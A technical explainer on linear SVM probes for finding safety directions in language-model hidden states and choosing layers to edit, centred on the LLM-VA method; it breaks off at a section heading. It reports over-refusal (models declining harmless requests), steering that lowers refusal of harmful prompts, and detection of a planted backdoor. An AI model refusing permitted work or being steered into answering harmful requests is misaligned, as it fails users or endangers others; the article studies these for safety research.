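# Linear SVM probes for finding safety directions in language models and choosing which layers to change

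## Background: hidden states, probes and two kinds of safety failure

A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. In AI safety research, the points are vectors that a language model computes while processing a request. Researchers group these vectors by whether the request is harmful or by whether the model answers it. They fit a classifier at each layer and treat the direction perpendicular to its boundary as a "safety direction", which they can use to monitor the model or change its behaviour. They choose which layers to change partly by how well the classifier separates the groups at each layer. The most detailed example is LLM-VA (Large Language Model Vector Alignment; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method that rewrites a model's weights so that whether the model answers depends on whether the request looks safe.

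### How a transformer processes a prompt

Nearly all chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding, typically a few thousand numbers long. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model often used in such experiments, has 32 layers.

Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes a weighted mix of information from that position and the ones before it. The MLP sublayer (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) applies the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately.

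Neither sublayer replaces what it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described as a communication channel shared by all the layers and called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two additions in layer $\ell$ as

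$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling steps. Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h_\ell$ the stream as it leaves. Working back to the bottom of the stack, $h_\ell$ equals the original embedding plus everything that every sublayer has added so far. The vector for one token at one depth is a hidden state.

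Because of this additive structure, a researcher can record either the running total at any depth or only what one sublayer has just added. Zhang and colleagues record the sublayer's contribution because they want to edit individual sublayers, and the total mixes the outputs of all the earlier ones.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status, which is one reason to look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful coordinates.

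### Why researchers read the last token

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the third token contains nothing about the fourth. Only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, and the reply begins from there. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that the model converts the hidden state at the final layer into scores for every possible next token. Whatever makes the model more likely to start with "Sure" or "I'm sorry" must therefore be present at the last position by the final layer.

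In a chat model, the last few tokens of the prompt are formatting markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, analyse the token just before the reply and treat it as the model's "decision state". For their steering experiments, they searched for the best position on validation data and chose the second-to-last token in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and the last one in Qwen-7B-Chat. "The last token" is therefore a loose convention. Joad and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier positions, such as the end of the user's own text, may already carry information about harm.

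A probe can also average over many tokens instead of reading only the last one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared last-token reading with a plain average and a learned weighting, for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B. The best method depended on the behaviour and the data. The last token is a sensible default for classifying prompts, but nobody has shown that it is the best choice in general.

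### Reading along a direction and pushing along it

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a property corresponds to a direction. For a unit vector $v$, the projection $v \cdot h$ measures how far a hidden state $h$ lies along $v$. If $v$ represents harmfulness, harmful prompts should have larger projections than harmless ones, and adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the hidden state should make the model behave as if the prompt were more harmful. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples in which the representation is curved or spreads over several interacting subspaces. They add that a direction that turns refusal on and off need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

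The hypothesis has two uses, probing and steering. In probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier on hidden states to check whether the property can be recovered from them, without changing the model. In steering, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A related operation, ablation, subtracts the component of $h$ along $v$.

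Probing and steering provide different kinds of evidence. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it. Barez and colleagues compare such unused information to something left over from earlier processing. Steering tests for an effect on behaviour, but it can work through side effects that have little to do with how the model normally reaches its output.

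The causal question may not matter much if the goal is only detection. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a deliberately planted backdoor, a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on. MacDiarmid's team built a direction using only contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, and it picked out the triggered cases almost perfectly. Anyone who plans to edit a model along a direction also needs evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour.

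### Where linear probes came from

The technique is older than chat models and began with image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of several image networks. They compared these probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, the probes' error in naming the pictured object fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest point they measured. The paper also gives an early reason for caution, because it shows that probes can perform well using features that did not come from training. On a small network for handwritten digits, passing the images through layers with random, untrained weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

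In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used a linear classifier to find a direction for a concept. They trained it to tell pictures of the concept, such as stripes, from random pictures, using a network's internal activations. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. They measured how sensitive the network's "zebra" score was to stripes by how the score changed after a small step along this vector. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original code used a linear SVM by default, so SVM normals have served as concept directions for nearly as long as concept vectors have existed. Because a random set of pictures also yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and kept only concepts with a consistent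 effect.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) grouped such methods for language models under the name "representation engineering". They mostly found directions without labels, by taking the main axis of variation among differences between paired prompts. Usually 5 to 128 examples were enough. They also distinguished reading from control and warned that what works for reading may fail for control.

### Jailbreaks and over-refusals

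A safety-trained model can fail in two ways. The first is a jailbreak, in which the model directly answers a harmful request, for example by explaining how to build a pipe bomb. Zhang and colleagues use the term whether or not the request is disguised, although in everyday use it implies a trick such as role-play. The second is an over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program because the question contains the word "kill".

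| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | correct | over-refusal |
| Harmful request | jailbreak | correct |

Ordinary test questions rarely provoke over-refusal, so it is easy to miss. XSTest, a 2024 benchmark, consists of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports on two prompt-based defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, for diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it left to right. With either defence, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions on average. On XSTest, they refused about 12% of prompts without a defence, and the two defences raised that rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

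The simplest remedy for jailbreaks is to find a refusal direction and push along it. A little algebra suggests why this disappoints. Let $r$ be a refusal direction of length one, and imagine that the model refuses whenever $r \cdot h$ exceeds some threshold. After steering, the projection becomes

$$r \cdot (h + \alpha r) = r \cdot h + \alpha .$$

Every prompt's score rises by the same amount, whether or not the prompt is harmful, so the prompts stay in the same order. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold for refusal. The model now refuses some harmful requests it used to answer, and also the harmless ones that scored just below the threshold.

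This account is simplified, because real models have many nonlinear layers after the point of intervention, but experimental results are mostly consistent with it. Joad and colleagues computed 11 refusal directions from prompts as varied as hate speech, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often, until it refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

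Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between safety and helpfulness in *OPIUM*. In Qwen2.5-7B, a refusal vector cut the rate of compliance with harmful prompts from 32.5% to 14.1%. It also cut full compliance with harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%, so the model lost about one point of helpfulness for each point of safety. Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 points of safety and lost about 5 of helpfulness. Steering can also make a model less safe. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering Gemma-7B-it towards compliance lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 85% to 53%, and that even steering it towards JSON, a data format, lowered the rate to 70%.

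Not every added vector involves this trade-off, however. Aravindan and colleagues also optimised a vector to make the model behave like the steered model on harmful prompts and like the original model on harmless ones. With this vector, Qwen2.5-7B complied fully with 61.3% of the harmless prompts and 27.5% of the harmful ones. Both figures were better than the unsteered model's, but most of the safety gain from the plain refusal vector was lost. Doing much better seems to require a change that affects harmful and harmless prompts differently, which LLM-VA is designed to make.

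### How to score a probe and a model

Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right. It is misleading when one class is rare, a problem that *α-TCAV* (2026) raises for concept vectors. If 95 of 100 prompts are harmless, a classifier that labels every prompt harmless is 95% accurate but detects none of the harmful ones. Accuracy also depends on the threshold between the classes.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because a threshold that suits one type of probe or one dataset may not suit another. However, a probe with an excellent AUROC can still misclassify many prompts if its threshold is badly set. Adding the same constant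 to every score, as the refusal dial does in the sketch above, doesn't change AUROC.

For the behaviour of the whole model, Zhang and colleagues use F1. They count harmless requests answered as true positives (TP), harmful requests answered as false positives (FP) and harmless requests refused as false negatives (FN), and compute

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

On a test set of 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, a model that answers 80 of the harmless ones and 30 of the harmful ones has an F1 score of 160/210, or about 0.76. A model that answers everything scores 0.67, and one that refuses everything scores 0. Because F1 used this way is much lower for blanket refusal than for blanket compliance, it is worth reading alongside the separate jailbreak and over-refusal rates.

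All of these numbers depend on the test data. A held-out test uses examples from the same source as the training data, which the researcher set aside before training. It can reveal that a probe has merely memorised its examples, but not that it relies on a quirk of the source, since the held-out examples share that quirk. An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source. For example, Bajwa and Poesio trained their high-stakes probe on single messages written by an AI model and tested it on real conversations of several turns. They base their conclusions on out-of-distribution tests, which is the right standard for safety directions because harmful and harmless prompts often come from different datasets with different phrasing.

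### The method in outline

Versions differ in detail, but the steps run roughly as follows.

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts. Run the model on them and note which ones it answers, usually with a second model as judge.
2. Record a hidden state for each prompt at every depth, normally at the last prompt token.
3. At each depth, fit a linear SVM to separate the two classes.
4. Take the unit vector perpendicular to the SVM's boundary, the SVM normal. Harmless against harmful prompts gives the benign vector; answered against refused prompts gives the answer vector.
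5. Score each depth and keep the best. Zhang and colleagues combine the SVM's accuracy with a measure of how closely its normal lines up with the one from the final residual stream. They score attention and MLP sublayers separately and call each a "layer", which is how they can select 42 "layers" in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B.
6. Intervene at the chosen depths, either by steering while the model runs or by editing its weights. LLM-VA edits the weights and then returns to step 2, for up to 30 rounds, because a change to one sublayer alters the input to all the later ones.

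## How a linear SVM turns hidden states into a direction

### The objective and its dual

Let $h_i$ be the vector recorded for prompt $i$ at one depth, and let $y_i$ be $+1$ if the prompt is harmless and $-1$ if it is harmful. Zhang and colleagues fit a separate SVM to the outputs of each sublayer by solving

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\ \|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\zeta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot h_i)\ \ge\ 1-\zeta_i,\quad \zeta_i\ge 0 .$$

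For the answer vector, only the labels change: $+1$ for answered and $-1$ for refused.

The points where $w\cdot h=0$ form the separating plane. Two parallel planes, where $w\cdot h$ equals $1$ and $-1$, lie on either side of it at a distance of $1/\|w\|$, called the margin. A shorter $w$ means a wider margin, which is why the objective includes the length of $w$. The hard-margin SVM allows no prompts between the two outer planes. If the classes can be separated, its solution is the separating plane with the widest margin, and the normal to that plane is the maximum-margin direction.

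The slack $\zeta_i$ measures how far prompt $i$ falls short of the outer plane on its own side. Slack is zero for a prompt on or beyond that plane. A slack between 0 and 1 means the prompt is inside the band but on the correct side, and a slack above 1 means it is on the wrong side. The constant $C$ sets how much weight training gives to reducing slack relative to widening the margin. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1.0, the default in the scikit-learn library, for every sublayer of all 12 models they tested.

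Most textbooks, and scikit-learn, put a factor of ½ in front of $\|w\|^2$. This only rescales $C$, so a value of 1.0 in the formula above equals 0.5 in the usual form. The values of $C$ below follow the usual form. The software may also differ from the formula. Scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* guide describes separate implementations called SVC and LinearSVC. Only LinearSVC has a switch for leaving out the bias, and by default it penalises the square of the slack. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which one they used. The choice can affect the normal at intermediate values of $C$, but not at the two extremes described below.

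The SVM also has an equivalent "dual" form, which shows where the direction comes from. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, write the solution as a weighted sum of the labelled examples,

$$w=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,y_i\,h_i ,$$

where the weights $\alpha_i\ge 0$ maximise

$$\sum_i \alpha_i-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,y_iy_j\,(h_i\cdot h_j).$$

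With slack allowed, no weight can exceed $C$. A prompt beyond its outer plane has zero weight, so removing it would leave $w$ unchanged. A prompt exactly on the plane can have any weight from 0 to $C$, and a prompt inside the band or on the wrong side has weight $C$. The prompts with nonzero weights are the support vectors.

The last step is to divide $w$ by its length, which gives the SVM normal $v=w/\|w\|$. Its sign follows from the labels, so the benign vector points towards the harmless prompts. Normalising discards the length of $w$, and with it the margin, so the unit normal doesn't show whether a sublayer separates the classes by a wide margin or only barely.

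### Four prompts in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. Two harmless prompts lie at $(1,0)$ and $(1,6)$, and two harmful ones at $(-1,0)$ and $(-2,0)$. The first coordinate separates the classes. The second might reflect something irrelevant, such as prompt length, that is unusual in one harmless prompt.

For the hard-margin SVM, the prompts at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ both require the first component of $w$ to be at least 1. The shortest vector that meets this requirement is $w=(1,0)$. It also satisfies the constraints from the other two prompts, so it is the solution. The margin is 1 and the separating plane is the vertical axis.

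The harmless prompts average $(1,3)$ and the harmful ones $(-1.5,0)$, so the mean difference is $(2.5,3)$, about 50 degrees away from the SVM normal. The prompt at $(1,6)$ causes all of this tilt. If it moved to $(1,60)$, the angle would grow to 85 degrees, but the SVM normal would not change.

Both directions classify all four prompts correctly with the threshold at zero, so accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which better represents harmfulness, or whether either does.

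### What leaving out the bias assumes

A standard SVM classifies by the sign of $w\cdot h+b$. Without the bias $b$, the separating plane must pass through the origin. Zhang and colleagues omit $b$ because, they report, the planes in their empirical analysis pass through the origin anyway. Omitting $b$ also simplifies the later weight edit, which treats a positive projection as "harmless" and a negative one as "harmful".

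This restriction can prevent the SVM from separating the classes. If all four prompts in the example moved three units to the right, a harmless prompt would be at $(4,0)$ and a harmful one at $(2,0)$. An SVM with a bias would still find the normal $(1,0)$, with $b=-3$. No plane through the origin could separate the classes, because these two prompts lie in the same direction from the origin.

In thousands of dimensions, a plane through the origin can nearly always separate the training prompts, as explained below, but its normal may have to tilt to make up for the missing bias. Suppose the four prompts moved by $(0.5,10)$ instead. Without a bias, the shortest $w$ that meets the constraints would be about $(1.130,-0.043)$. Its small second component, multiplied by the large second coordinate that all the prompts share, acts as a threshold. The tilt is only about 2 degrees, but an SVM with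 a bias would not need it.

Leaving out the bias matters more when the classes differ in size. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, show that in an SVM with a bias, the weights in the two classes have the same total. The vector $w$ therefore always runs from a weighted average of one class to a weighted average of the other. Without a bias, the totals can differ. In the extreme case where every prompt has the same weight, $w$ is proportional to

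$$n_+\mu_+-n_-\mu_- \;=\; \frac{n_++n_-}{2}\,(\mu_+-\mu_-)\;+\;\frac{n_+-n_-}{2}\,(\mu_++\mu_-),$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class averages and $n_+$ and $n_-$ the class sizes. The first term is the mean difference. The second depends on where the classes sit as a whole and disappears only if they are equally large or the averages cancel.

Zhang and colleagues use equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, so the benign vector avoids this problem. The answer vector may not avoid it, because the model's behaviour determines its classes. On their test set, Llama-3.1-8B answered 7% of the harmful prompts and 47% of the harmless ones, or about 27% overall, while Mistral-7B answered about 76% overall. If the training prompts are similar to the test prompts, the second term has opposite signs in the two models.

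A good check would be to fit the SVM with and without a bias at each sublayer and compare the normals. A fit without a bias always puts the boundary through the origin, so finding it there would prove nothing. Subtracting the mean of all recorded vectors before fitting would remove most of the difficulty, but the weight edit would then have to account for the shift.

### From the mean difference to the maximum margin

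When $C$ is very small, slack costs almost nothing, so the solution has a short $w$ and a margin wide enough to contain every prompt. Each prompt then has the maximum weight, $C$. With $n/2$ prompts in each class,

$$w=C\sum_i y_i h_i=\frac{Cn}{2}\,(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

When the two classes are the same size and $C$ is small enough that every point lies on or inside the margin, the SVM normal points in exactly the direction of the mean difference. When $C$ is large, slack is penalized heavily, and if the classes can be separated, the solution is the hard-margin one.

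Carmichael and Marron give thresholds for both extremes, for an SVM with a bias. Let $D$ be the greatest distance between a harmless and a harmful example, and $G$ the distance between the two classes' convex hulls (the smallest convex regions that contain them). With $m$ examples in each class, the normal is exactly the mean difference whenever

$$C<\frac{2}{mD^2},$$

and for separable classes it is the maximum-margin direction whenever

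$$C>\frac{2}{G^2}.$$

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the normal may reach either extreme sooner.

The four prompts show the whole transition. Solving the problem without a bias at several values of $C$ gives:

| $C$ | Angle between the SVM normal and $(1,0)$ | Prompts with nonzero weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50° | all four, equally |
| 0.05 | 30° | all four |
| 0.10 | 13° | all four |
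| 0.20 | 9° | all four |
| 0.30 | 6° | all except $(-2,0)$ |
| 0.50 and above | 0° | $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ |

As $C$ increases, the SVM normal points along the mean difference until $C=1/41$, or about 0.024, and reaches the maximum-margin direction at $C=0.5$. Carmichael and Marron's formulas give 0.022 and 0.5 for these two thresholds. The direction of the SVM normal therefore depends on $C$, and in this small example the mean-difference and maximum-margin directions are 50 degrees apart.

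Neither end is always better. Carmichael and Marron simulated two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with about 50 points in each class and averages that differed in one coordinate. For such data, the difference between the true averages is the best possible direction. Over 200 repetitions, an SVM whose $C$ they chose by cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data) misclassified an average of 25.95% of new points, compared with 23.95% for the mean difference. Correcting the SVM's bias lowered its error to 24.80%, so some of the gap came from the bias rather than the direction. The four prompts suited the SVM better because one class varied widely along a coordinate unrelated to the label.

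### The same C in different units

Suppose a researcher multiplies every recorded vector by a constant $s$. This shouldn't change which direction separates the classes, but it does change the SVM normal when $C$ stays fixed. To see why, substitute $u=sw$ in the objective with the usual factor of ½:

$$\frac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot sh_i\bigr)=\frac{1}{s^2}\Bigl[\frac12\|u\|^2+Cs^2\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i\,u\cdot h_i\bigr)\Bigr].$$

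The bracketed expression is the original objective with $Cs^2$ in place of $C$, and $u$ points the same way as $w$. Multiplying the activations by $s$ therefore has the same effect on the normal's direction as multiplying $C$ by $s^2$.

With $C=1$, the four prompts give the maximum-margin direction. Dividing all the coordinates by 10 and keeping $C=1$ is equivalent to using $C=0.01$ on the original data. The normal then points along the mean difference, 50 degrees from the maximum-margin direction.

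The scale of hidden states differs much more between real models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured how much hidden states vary within a class, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Variance and the effective $C$ both grow with the square of the scale. If the two models' hidden states differed only in scale, $C=1.0$ in Gemma would be equivalent to a $C$ of 400,000 to 700,000 in Llama.

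Those figures are for the residual stream, while Zhang and colleagues fit their SVMs to sublayer outputs in an earlier version of Gemma, so the exact ratio doesn't carry over. The same difficulty still applies, including within a single model, because some sublayers add much longer vectors than others. With one fixed $C$, the normal may be close to the mean difference at some depths and close to the maximum-margin direction at others. When the normal or its accuracy changes between sublayers, part of the change may come from activation size.

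The developers of scikit-learn strongly recommend scaling data before fitting an SVM, for example by giving each feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. But dividing each coordinate $j$ by its own standard deviation $\sigma_j$ changes the shape of the data as well as its size, and the researcher must divide each component of the fitted normal by $\sigma_j$ to express it in the model's original coordinates. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates, which Elhage and colleagues showed to be arbitrary in the residual stream. It is simpler to divide all vectors at one depth by a single number, such as their typical length. Choosing $C$ separately at each depth on validation data would also work.

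### More dimensions than prompts

Researchers usually train probes on fewer prompts than a hidden state has dimensions. Zhang and colleagues take 500 prompts from each of four datasets and train on 80% of them, or 1,600 prompts. Hidden states have 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model in the study.

In 1965, Thomas Cover derived a formula for the number of two-class labellings of a set of points that a plane through the origin can separate perfectly. There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, and $F(n,d)$ is the number that can be separated this way. The formula assumes the points are "in general position", meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

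Add one new point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the enlarged set. It extends to two if some separating plane can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring a plane to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so $F(n,d-1)$ labellings have this property. Hence

$$F(n+1,d)=F(n,d)+F(n,d-1),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad F(n,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

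If $n$ is no greater than $d$, the sum covers all the binomial coefficients, so $F(n,d)=2^n$ and every labelling is separable, including random ones. In 4,096 dimensions, this holds for up to 4,096 prompts. The share of separable labellings is still practically 100% at 7,500 prompts and falls to one half at 8,192.

A linear probe that classifies 1,600 training prompts perfectly therefore provides no evidence that the model represents harm. A researcher could label the prompts by coin toss, and some plane through the origin would still separate them. With a finite $C$, the SVM may misclassify some prompts to get a wider margin, so its training accuracy can fall below 100%. That accuracy then depends on $C$ and the scale of the activations as well as on the data.

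Only prompts that the SVM did not train on can provide such evidence. Zhang and colleagues use validation accuracy when they score sublayers. Cover's result also weakens one possible argument for leaving out the bias. His theorem concerns planes through the origin, so finding such a plane for the training prompts doesn't show that the classes naturally lie on opposite sides of it.

### Which prompts determine the normal

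Zhang and colleagues prefer the SVM normal to the mean difference. They argue that the normal depends mainly on support vectors, which lie near the boundary, so it is less sensitive to extreme points and heavy-tailed data. This holds for the four-prompt example at large $C$, but it needs qualifying when there are more dimensions than prompts.

In many dimensions, support vectors stop being a select group. Independent random vectors of similar length are nearly perpendicular there, and each example can reach its outer plane through its own nearly private direction. Hsu and colleagues proved that, when the number of dimensions is large enough relative to the number of examples, almost certainly every training example is a support vector. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, located the transition for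 data that vary equally in all directions. It occurs at about

$$d=2n\ln n .$$

For 256 examples, the number of prompts in Zhang and colleagues' preliminary analysis, the formula gives about 2,800 dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has more than that, so every prompt would be a support vector. For the 1,600 prompts of the main experiment, the threshold is about 23,600, well above the 4,096 available. But most prompts would still be support vectors. Hsu and colleagues quote an approximation by Buhot and Gordon for the typical share,

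$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\pi}}\;e^{-1/(2\delta)},\qquad \delta=\frac nd ,$$

which comes to about 86% here. The formula is meant for values of $\delta$ much smaller than the 0.39 in this case, so 86% is a rough figure.

Real hidden states do not vary equally in all directions, and this can reduce the number considerably. Hsu and colleagues replace $d$ with two "effective dimensions" computed from the variances $\lambda_j$ along the data's main axes:

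$$d_2=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j\lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},\qquad d_\infty=\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j}{\max_j\lambda_j}.$$

Their proof requires $d_2$ to be much larger than $n$ and $d_\infty$ to be much larger than $n\ln n$. If a single axis accounts for a tenth of the variance, $d_\infty$ is only 10, however many coordinates the model has. In one illustration, they fitted SVMs to 32 points with 32,769 features. All 32 points were support vectors when $d_2$ was about 108 and $d_\infty$ about 22, but only 18 were when $d_2$ was about 3 and $d_\infty$ about 2.

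Harmful and harmless prompts have different average hidden states, which those results don't assume. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2020) studies classes with different averages. With enough dimensions, every example still becomes a support vector, but this takes more dimensions when the averages are further apart. In simulations with 1,500 dimensions and up to 150 examples, the share of support vectors fell as the class averages moved apart. The paper's guarantee doesn't hold when one axis has much more variance than the others.

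Counting the nonzero weights for each sublayer would be an easy way to test how far Zhang and colleagues' argument holds there, but they don't report the count. Their soft margin makes a high count more likely, since every prompt inside the band has the maximum weight. If the effective $C$ is small enough, all the prompts are support vectors with equal weights, and the normal is the mean difference that Zhang and colleagues wanted to improve on.

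In a hard-margin fit, all the support vectors of one class have exactly the same projection on the normal, so when a large share of the examples are support vectors, many projections coincide. Marron, Todd and Ahn named this effect "data piling" in 2007. With $n$ examples in general position and at least $n-1$ dimensions, some directions project each entire class onto a single point. The maximal data piling direction is the one that puts the two points furthest apart. Carmichael and Marron proved that the normal of a hard-margin SVM with a bias is always the maximal data piling direction of its support vectors.

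The fitting procedure alone can therefore produce two sharp, well-separated peaks in a histogram of training prompts along such a normal. New prompts will be more spread out. According to *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022), statisticians have not considered the maximal data piling direction a suitable classifier, because it depends too much on the training data and generalises poorly. Piling is not harmful in itself, though, since the paper also describes other directions that pile up independent test data as the number of dimensions grows and the number of examples stays fixed. Carmichael and Marron mention that even the maximal direction can do well when the noise is strongly correlated. Plots of held-out prompts would show whether the separation carries over to new data.

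Even when every prompt is a support vector, the SVM can still be less sensitive to extreme points than the mean difference, though for a different reason. In that case, the SVM without a bias is the shortest $w$ that satisfies $w\cdot h_i=y_i$ for every training prompt. If the recorded vectors are roughly perpendicular, each weight $\alpha_i$ is about $1/\|h_i\|^2$, so each prompt contributes a vector of length about $1/\|h_i\|$ to $w$. Unusually long vectors therefore contribute less to $w$ than short ones, whereas they contribute more to the mean difference.

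Wrong labels can affect the SVM more than the mean difference. Suppose the example has a fifth prompt at $(-1,0.5)$, among the harmful ones, that is mislabelled as harmless. The mean difference rotates by less than one degree. The hard-margin normal rotates by 76 degrees, from $(1,0)$ to the direction of $(1,4)$, because the plane must now pass between two close neighbours. With slack allowed and $C=1$, the normal still rotates by 27 degrees. Labels near the boundary are often doubtful, such as those for requests whose harmfulness is debatable or for partial answers that a judge model must count as either answers or refusals. An SVM with a large effective $C$ is more robust than the mean difference to extreme vectors but less robust to labelling errors of this kind.

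### Logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant

Many probing papers use logistic regression instead of an SVM. It fits a probability that each prompt is harmless, by minimising

$$\sum_i\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot h_i}\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a formula very similar to the SVM's dual:

$$w=\frac1\lambda\sum_i p_i\,y_i\,h_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the fitted classifier assigns to the wrong label for prompt $i$. Every prompt has some weight, and the weight fades gradually as the prompt moves away from the boundary on its correct side. When the penalty $\lambda$ is very large, $w$ is close to zero and every $p_i$ is close to ½. With balanced classes, the direction is then the mean difference, as it is for an SVM with a small $C$.

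The two methods also agree at the opposite extreme, when logistic regression has no penalty and the classes can be separated. The loss then has no minimum, because lengthening a $w$ that separates the classes always reduces it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that under gradient descent the direction of $w$ still converges to the normal of the hard-margin SVM without a bias. As $w$ grows, each prompt's influence shrinks exponentially with its distance from the plane, so eventually only the nearest prompts affect its direction.

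The direction converges very slowly. The loss falls roughly as $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, but the error in the direction falls only as $1/\ln t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the error in the direction, so a researcher who stops when the loss looks negligible may still be far from the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues also point out that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, a standard choice for training neural networks, can lead to a different direction. A penalty leads to the maximum margin if it shrinks towards zero, but generally not if it stays fixed.

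The Fisher discriminant takes a different approach. It adjusts the mean difference for how much the prompts vary within each class:

$$w\propto\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance matrix. Directions in which prompts of the same class differ widely count for less. In the four-prompt example, the within-class variance along the second coordinate is 36 times that along the first, so the Fisher direction is only 2 degrees from $(1,0)$. It nearly matches the hard-margin normal even though it uses all four prompts and pays no special attention to the boundary.

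When there are fewer prompts than dimensions, $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker use $(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ controls how much the covariance affects the result. When $\lambda$ is very large, the result points along the mean difference. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, it points along the part of the mean difference that is perpendicular to all variation within the training classes. This is the maximal data piling direction, because all training prompts in a class project to the same point on it. An SVM with a bias finds the same direction at large $C$ if every prompt is a support vector.

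The choice of classifier may therefore matter less than the strength of regularisation, which is how heavily training penalises a long $w$. A small $C$ or a large $\lambda$ makes regularisation stronger. With balanced classes and strong regularisation, all three methods give the mean-difference direction. When regularisation is weak and there are many more dimensions than prompts, they give the same or similar directions. Two SVMs with different effective values of $C$ can differ more than an SVM and a logistic probe with comparable regularisation. An SVM direction fitted to small activations may already be close to the mean difference, which affects comparisons between the two for steering.

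## Two labels, two directions: whether the input is safe and whether the model will answer

LLM-VA fits a benign vector and an answer vector to the same hidden states, using labels for whether the input is safe and whether the model will answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the two vectors are nearly perpendicular and concluded that models judge safety and decide whether to answer independently. Their weight edit is meant to repair this supposed independence.

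### Where the labels come from

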